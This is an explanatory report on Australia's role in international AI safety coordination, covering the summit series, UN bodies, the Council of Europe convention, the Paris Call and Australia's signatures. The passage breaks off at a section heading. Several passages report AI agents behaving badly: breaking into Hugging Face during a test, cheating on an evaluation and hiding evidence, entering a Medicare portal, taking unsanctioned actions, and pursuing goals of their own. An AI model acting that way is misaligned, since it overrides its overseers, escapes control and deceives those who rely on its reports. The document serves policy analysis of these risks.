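# Australia and international coordination on AI safety: what joining involves, and the case for and against

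## What does taking part in AI safety coordination involve?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Since 2023 governments have tried to do part of this work together by holding summits, testing models jointly, setting up a scientific panel at the United Nations and, since September 2026, discussing a new international institution. Australia has joined in, although no Australian company builds the most capable systems. Taking part can mean as little as a prime minister signing a one-page statement or as much as accepting outside inspection, so the duties and costs vary widely.

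### Frontier AI and who builds it

These systems are general-purpose. One model can write text and computer code and answer scientific questions, and may also work as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Developers train such models on very large datasets using specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

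Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England and published by the UK government, similarly refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition changes as the technology advances, so any rule for frontier AI needs a threshold that someone keeps up to date.

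Few countries can afford to compete in developing advanced AI. According to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Computing capacity is even more concentrated, with about 75% of the world total in the United States, 15% in China, 5% in the European Union and roughly 5% everywhere else, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below the frontier, based on estimates of training computation and a threshold taken from a Californian law.

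### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI tool to cause harm. In late 2025, attackers used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, in a series of cyberattacks. The attackers were allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

Malfunction covers cases where a system fails at its job. Bengio and colleagues list mundane current examples: invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. Agents make malfunction more dangerous because they may act on a mistake before anyone can step in.

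Loss of control is harder to define. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that during an internal test its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, examined the case in September. According to the panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents were pursuing a goal that no developer had given them. They were cheating on an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and went to great lengths to hide the evidence.

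Loss of control should be treated separately from malfunctions, although Bengio and colleagues classify it as one. Developers can often reduce ordinary errors by making a system more competent. But if a capable system is working towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, which researchers call misalignment, more competence can make the problem worse.

Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this. The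 breach does not meet their stricter definition, because people stopped it. It does make part of their February assessment outdated, since that assessment relied on evidence from before December 2025 and found warning signs mainly in laboratory experiments. The panel does not predict that severe loss of control will happen.

### Why the risks cross borders

Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but a user can produce it wherever the model is available. A country that only uses the model can regulate the hospital, bank or school that deploys it, but has much less power over the company that trained it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the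 numerical settings that make a model work, and nobody can recall them after publication.

AI agents can also affect Australia more directly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government Medicare portal, with no Australian developer involved.

The governments at Bletchley called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that cooperation was the best response. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, and treat where coordination is needed, and in what form, as an open question. Without coordination, they write, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and incompatible national standards can split markets. But coordination also limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can mean long negotiations between countries that want different things.

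### Middle powers

Countries that have to deal with AI models developed elsewhere are often called middle powers. A middle power has real diplomatic and economic influence but is not a superpower. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on which countries qualify. Schwab and colleagues note that the usual criteria include military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and how a country's diplomats describe it.

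Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues don't require a jurisdiction to be wealthy, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on AI providers. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how companies deploy their models.

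Australia fits nearly any of these definitions. It is wealthy, has defence alliances and regional influence, and has no frontier developer. It also presents itself this way. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* places the country among "global middle powers" and reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's view that middle-sized nations should have more say over the response to AI. He was in the United States partly to seek a seat for Australia on the UN Security Council. This does not establish how much influence Australia has over a company in California.

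### From declaration to verification

Governments can take part in six main ways, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest commitment. A country can use several at once.

**Signing a declaration.** A declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duty. Officials negotiate the wording, and a leader or minister signs. This takes some staff time, and a government that later does nothing, or does the opposite, can expect some awkwardness or criticism but no other penalty. The commitments are loosely worded. At Bletchley, for example, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent, often "as appropriate". In September 2026 Albanese and 21 other leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They want mandatory testing before release, common standards, shared reporting of serious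 incidents, and work towards an international institution. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation.

To join technical work, a government needs access to AI models and staff who can test them. Many countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and advise on their risks. Australia's AI Safety Institute employs its own specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. It takes part in joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Past exercises have covered how AI performs in different languages and whether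 agents leak data or enable fraud. The costs, mainly salaries and computing, recur every year. A government that stops contributing breaks no law, but it is likely to learn less from its partners and have less influence over how they test.

Sharing incident reports requires a government to decide what counts as a serious incident, find out when one happens, and pass the information on. Finding out is the difficult step, because the company involved usually knows most and may prefer to keep quiet. It normally requires a legal duty to report and someone to enforce it. Sharing can also be diplomatically awkward, because a report may expose a weakness in a government's own systems or embarrass a company based in an allied country. If the arrangement is voluntary, a government that withholds reports risks little beyond its partners withholding theirs.

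Participating countries would have many incidents to share. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though they caution that such counts are incomplete. They also cite 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action, which Britain's AI Security Institute recorded across ten evaluation runs. A reporting system that covers only actual harm can easily miss such events, and Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the rules they mapped.

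**Adopting common standards.** A common standard is a shared specification of how to test, document or secure a model. A government adopts one by writing it into law, into the conditions for selling to public agencies, or into guidance. It gives up some freedom to tailor the rules to local conditions, and companies bear the cost of compliance. A regulator can penalise a company that ignores a standard written into law, but ignoring guidance has few consequences. If a government departs from the standard, other countries may stop accepting its test results.

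Most countries have so far preferred non-binding measures. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. A country can therefore adopt a standard in full without placing any legal obligation on the company that built the model.

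**Ratifying a treaty.** A treaty binds a state in international law once the state consents to it, usually by ratification. The government must bring its domestic law into line with the treaty, and this duty continues under later governments unless the country withdraws. If a state breaks the treaty, other parties can demand that it stop and make good the damage, and they can use any dispute procedure in the treaty, such as arbitration. A treaty's effect depends heavily on its drafting, and one full of vague duties may change less than a standard that a regulator enforces. Albanese has called for the United States and China to agree on a global AI pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

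Taking part may involve **accepting verification**, which means checks that a state or company is doing what it promised. For AI, that could require a government to let outsiders examine developers' models, records or data centres, and to pass laws that make companies cooperate. Such access would expose commercial and security secrets. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September call with Finland's president, has compared their proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites and can report states to the UN Security Council for breaking their commitments. No equivalent procedure exists for frontier AI, so the consequences of failing an inspection would depend on what states agreed. The direct burden on Australia would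 probably be light, because most of what inspectors would want to see is in the United States and China.

### How Australia binds itself

The Australian Constitution gives the power to make treaties to the executive, in practice the prime minister and other ministers. Parliament had no formal role in overseeing treaties until reforms in 1996, as Ducker recounts in *Joint Standing Committee on Treaties*.

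The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) sets out the procedure for making a treaty in its guidance note *Australia's treaty-making process*. The responsible minister obtains a mandate from the foreign minister or Cabinet, and officials negotiate the text. The relevant ministers and the Federal Executive Council, which formally advises the Governor-General, then approve the text. This takes around eight weeks, and Australia signs only afterwards. Signing does not yet bind the country. The Rule of Law Education Centre describes it as a sign of willingness to continue the process.

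The government next tables the treaty in both Houses of Parliament with a national interest analysis, which explains the obligations, the regulatory and financial effects, and the results of consultation with states, industry and others. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties invites submissions, usually holds public hearings, and reports within 15 or 20 joint sitting days, depending on the type of treaty. Joint sitting days are days when both Houses sit, so the calendar time varies, and DFAT tells agencies to allow four to six months. The committee recently went through this process for a defence treaty with Papua New Guinea and supported ratification (Parliament of Australia, *Treaties Committee recommends ratification of Papua New Guinea-Australia Mutual Defence Treaty*).

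Its report is only advisory. Parliament has more power when a treaty requires a change in Australian law, because both Houses must pass that change before the treaty enters into force for Australia. The Racial Discrimination Act 1975, for instance, implements a UN convention. Parliament has no such veto over a treaty that needs no new law. For a treaty among many countries, the Executive Council then gives a further approval and Australia deposits its instrument of ratification, the document that records its consent to be bound.

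DFAT estimates that approval and parliamentary scrutiny alone take six to eight months from the end of negotiations. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Role of the Committee*, the government can move faster by exempting urgent or sensitive treaties from the usual tabling period, but generally only where the national interest requires it.

A memorandum of understanding avoids nearly all of this. It records a political commitment between governments and creates no legal rights or duties. DFAT's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* sets out the wording to use, such as "will" instead of the "shall" used in treaties. DFAT must clear the text before signature, mainly to make sure nothing in it sounds binding. Under the model text, the two governments settle disputes by consultation, without a court or tribunal, and either can leave with six months'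 notice. Joint statements such as the September call are also non-binding. DFAT's guidance concerns foreign governments, so it does not cover the AI Safety Institute's memorandums with frontier AI companies.

The choice between a treaty and a memorandum depends partly on the subject. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *International Law* lists defence, trade, human rights and extradition among the areas where Australian practice calls for a treaty, and adds that significant financial commitments should ideally take that form too. Countries can test AI models jointly under a memorandum, but an institution with membership fees and a right to inspect would very likely need a treaty. Memorandums also receive less scrutiny, because the government does not have to table them and DFAT does not keep a collection of them. However, either House or a minister can ask the treaties committee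 to look into one.

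## Which international initiatives exist?

Governments have produced one treaty on AI, and it deals with human rights more than with the most capable models. The other initiatives are summit declarations, scientific assessments, UN meetings and voluntary codes, none of which binds anyone. Their memberships overlap and new texts usually build on old ones, so governments have agreed on less than the number of initiatives suggests.

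### The summits

The summit series began at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the European Union and 28 governments, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to Computer Weekly, they planned to identify AI risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop risk-based policies in each country. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. Under the text published by the UK government, national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

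A separate agreement with companies had more practical effect. TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit* describes a framework for governments to help test models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public welfare. The aim was to avoid leaving safety testing to developers alone. Britain assigned this work to a new AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced a declaration by governments and a set of promises by companies. Ten governments and the European Union, but not China, signed the declaration. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the signatories wanted cooperation "to advance AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", so safety was now one of three aims. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward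 International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they agreed to make their testing methods more compatible and raised the possibility of sharing information about models' capabilities and risks. The Network grew out of this annex.

The companies' promises, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more specific. Sixteen developers agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published such frameworks. But each company sets its own limits and decides whether a model has crossed them, and no government can penalise a company that changes its mind.

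By the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, according to Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

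The AI Action Summit closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six priorities, most of them about access, innovation, jobs and sustainability. The second priority lists "safe" among seven qualities AI should have. Participants praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but asked nothing further of frontier developers. On other subjects, nine countries launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and participants agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

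The signatory list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His objection was strange because the statement regulates nobody, and Olson makes much the same point. She also quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He called such ambiguous pledges a step backwards and wanted governments to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory.

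India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its closing declaration, which again relied on voluntary initiatives. Speakers did discuss safety coordination at an event run by AI Safety Connect. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* lists ministers from Singapore and Malaysia among them. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

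The subject probably changed for more than one reason. The Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, saw regulation as the main danger. Many more countries also joined the series, and governments without an AI industry often worry as much about missing AI's benefits as about its risks. A wider agenda gave them a reason to attend. The wider agenda also diluted the summits' original purpose, and no later summit has matched the Seoul commitments on frontier safety.

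### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also backed a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. It leaves policy recommendations to governments.

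Governments have no duty to act on the report. In the UK government's Seoul annex, the signatories said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". The report is useful to a country like Australia because it gives a government with few specialists of its own a careful account of the evidence at almost no cost. The government can also cite the same account when negotiating with others. The timetable is a drawback, since the Hugging Face breach made part of the second edition out of date within six months.

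### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has a scientific body too, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Earlier, in 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory group for one year, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

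Bengio therefore leads both reviews, and they cover many of the same subjects. The UN panel differs in its mandate, since it answers to a body of all 193 member states, including many that took no part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits.

In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, the panel found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could regulate it, and that scientists could not rule out catastrophic harm. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* reports that the panel also found the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Many countries could not assess advanced systems themselves, and existing safety tools often depended on the limited test data that companies chose to disclose. The panel urged governments to cooperate more and to invest in technical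 expertise.

Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report harder for a sceptical government to dismiss. It also means the panel will tend to be late, since consensus takes time to form and the technology changes within months.

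The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has addressed part of this problem with a shorter format, the thematic brief. It published the first on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

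A failure in one company can spread across borders, so the brief treats AI safety as a possible concern for countries' shared security, in addition to a question of how companies are run. It also suggests that governments can borrow from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards are already routine. The panel doubts that these measures will be enough for agents that can understand a safeguard and plan around it.

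### UN meetings in 2026

The General Assembly resolution of August 2025 also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres asked delegates for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

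About 170 countries took part. Guterres later said that 111 of them had never before joined an international debate on AI. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and the Geneva meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated text.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the discussions on safety with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) argue that developers should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed thresholds. They also point out that the panel's scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other, and they want a formal channel between the two groups before the next session in May 2027. They propose a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate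 science panel, so that poorer countries can afford to attend.

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council discussed AI, as it had in 2023 and 2024. France's foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Council can impose binding duties on all UN members, but a European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times said the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control. The speakers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

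The governments disagreed more than the companies did. France called for an international regulatory framework, and China for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States opposed any global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told countries to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. A day earlier, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The United States prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can also veto any resolution there.

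An essay in IPS Journal criticises the meeting on other grounds. Apart from member states' representatives, none of the speakers was a woman or came from civil society or the global South. The Council's peace and security mandate also kept AI's effects on jobs, inequality and mental health off the agenda. The essay's wider complaint is that so many UN bodies now deal with AI that none is in charge.

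The most recent meeting was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres called on member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. At the closing press conference he put it more modestly, and dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes his call from Bridgetown for governments to "begin discussions".

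The framework would bring together safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent evaluators would check advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents across borders. Guterres wants national approaches that work together, without every country having to follow the same one. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill describes it as a structure countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure. Low-income countries have a real need for this, with six incident response teams compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited.

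The organisers never planned a negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the hosts. The declaration contains no firm funding, although Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about US$3 billion for a fund to help countries build AI expertise. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the one-year deadline will fall to his successor.

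Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thinks a government that buys an AI system should have the right to switch it off, as a condition of purchase. A small country could ask for that without waiting for a UN framework, although a supplier might decline the sale.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024, after more than two years of negotiation, it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention opened for signature that September and had 13 signatories by 11 February 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They included the European Union, Britain, the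 United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

The central duty concerns governments' own use of AI. Countries that join must have laws requiring public bodies to assess the risks that a system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The duty regarding companies is looser. States need only "address risks and impacts" from private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, which Lowy Institute's *A first step on the long road to global AI regulation* (2024) describes as a significantly lower threshold. Each state can apply the treaty's own obligations to companies or use other measures.

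The treaty does not cover defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exclusion matters for frontier AI. For example, the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so it is debatable whether the treaty applied to it.

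The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Lowy Institute expected this to happen in 2025, but the year ended without enough ratifications. States that ratify the treaty must report on what they have done, and a conference of the parties will discuss the results, but no court or inspector enforces it.

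Countries outside Europe can join the treaty in two ways. Those that helped negotiate it, including Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and several Latin American countries, can sign and ratify it directly. Others must wait until it is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The obstacles for Australia are therefore domestic: a Cabinet decision, review by the treaties committee and any changes in law the government considered necessary.

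The Lowy Institute saw a case for signing the treaty early, because doing so could push the government towards stronger limits on public-sector AI and give Australia a larger role in setting rules. It acknowledged that most states with solid risk assessment systems would already comply. Signing may be worthwhile as a human rights measure, but the treaty does little to manage frontier AI because it contains no tests for powerful models and no thresholds.

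### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima process

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its voluntary AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that adhere to them support AI that is transparent, secure, accountable and respectful of human rights. The principles are broad and apply to all AI. Their definition of an AI system has been more influential than their advice, and both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use versions of it.

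The G7 group of large advanced economies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. The process led to a code of conduct that October for organisations developing advanced AI. The code asks them to test for risks before and after release, report on their models' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect models against theft. Companies can publish answers to a common questionnaire that the OECD runs, which makes it easier to compare companies, but nobody checks whether the answers are complete.

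The G7 has followed the same path as the summits. At its meeting in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, leaders and company executives had a working lunch on "a safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI, according to the G7 Information Centre (2026).

### The Paris Call

Safety returned to the top of the agenda in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents, but largely outside the summit series. The Call for Control came in September. On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It focuses much more on frontier models than the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, and the two are not connected. Governments and developers both signed it, whereas in Seoul they signed separate documents.

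The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins with three points of consensus: the need for predictable regulation; quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification; and rigorous evaluation standards. Three commitments follow. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, in which some promises are worded much more strongly than others.

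**A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** Policymakers, researchers and developers will work towards shared technical standards, tools and methods for testing frontier models. These will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could help countries with small testing teams, which now have to compare company reports written in different ways. But the signatories set no date and do not define "non-sensitive".

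The second commitment concerns **responsibility and accountability**, and contains the companies' most specific promises. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Rules on product release don't cover those settings, and OpenAI's agents escaped from one. The promise of outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could read this as permission to continue its current practices.

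Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This requires little in most countries, because few have such standards for frontier models. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards from models with published weights, but do not promise to prevent it.

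**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and developing rapid alert systems. For serious cyber incidents and failures of AI control, however, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories and passing on timely information. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make one firmer promise, to offer confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation.

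Six governments signed at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). So did four non-profit groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri (Haber, *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

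Sources differ on who signed. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments as signing on the day, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that leaders of those three countries attended, but counts only six signatures. The Dutch government may have counted some attendees as signatories. Australia is not on either list.

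The number of states then tripled in two weeks, while at most one or two more developers joined. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill put the total at 17 states and 10 developers. In a video message to the summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX.

Critics have focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked strong enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that voluntary standards had failed before and that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also questions how much the promises can achieve without the two countries that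 lead in AI.

The text largely supports the critics. The signatories want immediate results on verification, among other subjects, but none of the three commitments creates a way to check whether a company has kept its word. Still, the promises on shutdown and disclosure are public and fairly concrete, so journalists, investors and governments can hold a company to them. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. No government has yet adopted that rule, but if a large market such as the European Union did, the call would start to resemble regulation.

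### The initiatives compared

| Initiative | Members | Legal force | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU | None | Declaration on frontier AI risks; agreement on government testing |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 10 governments and the EU; 16 companies | None | Declaration; companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the US and Britain | None | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
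| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | None | Declaration and voluntary initiatives |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Advisers from more than 30 countries | None | Regular scientific review |
| UN scientific panel, created August 2025 | 40 experts from 37 countries | None; advisory | Preliminary report; brief on loss of control |
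| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members; about 170 countries attended | None | Co-chairs' summary |
| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | 15 Council members, with invited speakers | None from this meeting | Public debate |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Hosted by the UN and Barbados | None | Call for a risk management framework |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | 13 signatories by February 2025 | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Duties to assess AI's risks to human rights |
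| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | OECD members and other adherents | None | General principles; widely used definition of AI |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | G7 governments; companies take part voluntarily | None | Code of conduct; company reports |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 governments and 10 companies at launch; 18 leaders and 11 companies by 23 November | None | Commitments on evaluation, accountability and early warning |

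## What has Australia signed and built?

Australia has signed most of the main declarations on frontier AI, usually at launch, but took longer to build anything at home. The government announced a safety institute 18 months after endorsing the idea in Seoul, with an annual budget about one-sixteenth that of its British counterpart.

### The signatures

Australia was among the 28 governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul Declaration with the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, making it one of ten countries to sign alongside the EU. Most of the signatories went on to form the Network. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the country as a founding member, although Australia had no such institute when the Network first met in November 2024.

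In Paris in February 2025, Australia signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that its two closest allies, the United States and Britain, had refused to sign. This was a small act of independence that carried little risk. That September, in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025) on AI, Foreign Minister Penny Wong warned of great dangers "if we fail to act now and if we fail to act together".

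Albanese signed the Call for Control a year later, again without the United States or the United Kingdom. The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. France, Japan and South Korea are also missing from it. The Call places stronger demands on AI companies than any other text Australia has signed, because it calls for mandatory testing before release. Australian law did not require such testing at the time.

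In the same week he spoke to a UN coalition on protecting children in the age of AI. According to AAP's *'Wait and see'*, he listed the exploitation of children, biological weapons and loss of control among the risks, and said they would increasingly cross borders. Australia has more credibility on protecting children than on frontier models. Its ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and more than 20 countries have since announced or introduced age limits.

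### What Australia has not joined

Australia helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention but was not among its signatories in February 2025. The most likely reason is that joining might require new legislation, and by late 2025 the Albanese government had reportedly given up on a dedicated AI law.

Australia was not among the six governments that Macron's office announced as signatories when the Paris Call launched in November 2026. Its absence is harder to explain because the Call needs no legislation. All six except France had signed the Call for Control alongside Albanese seven weeks earlier. Australia may have joined since, but later counts of signatories did not name the countries.

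### Eighteen months from Seoul to an institute

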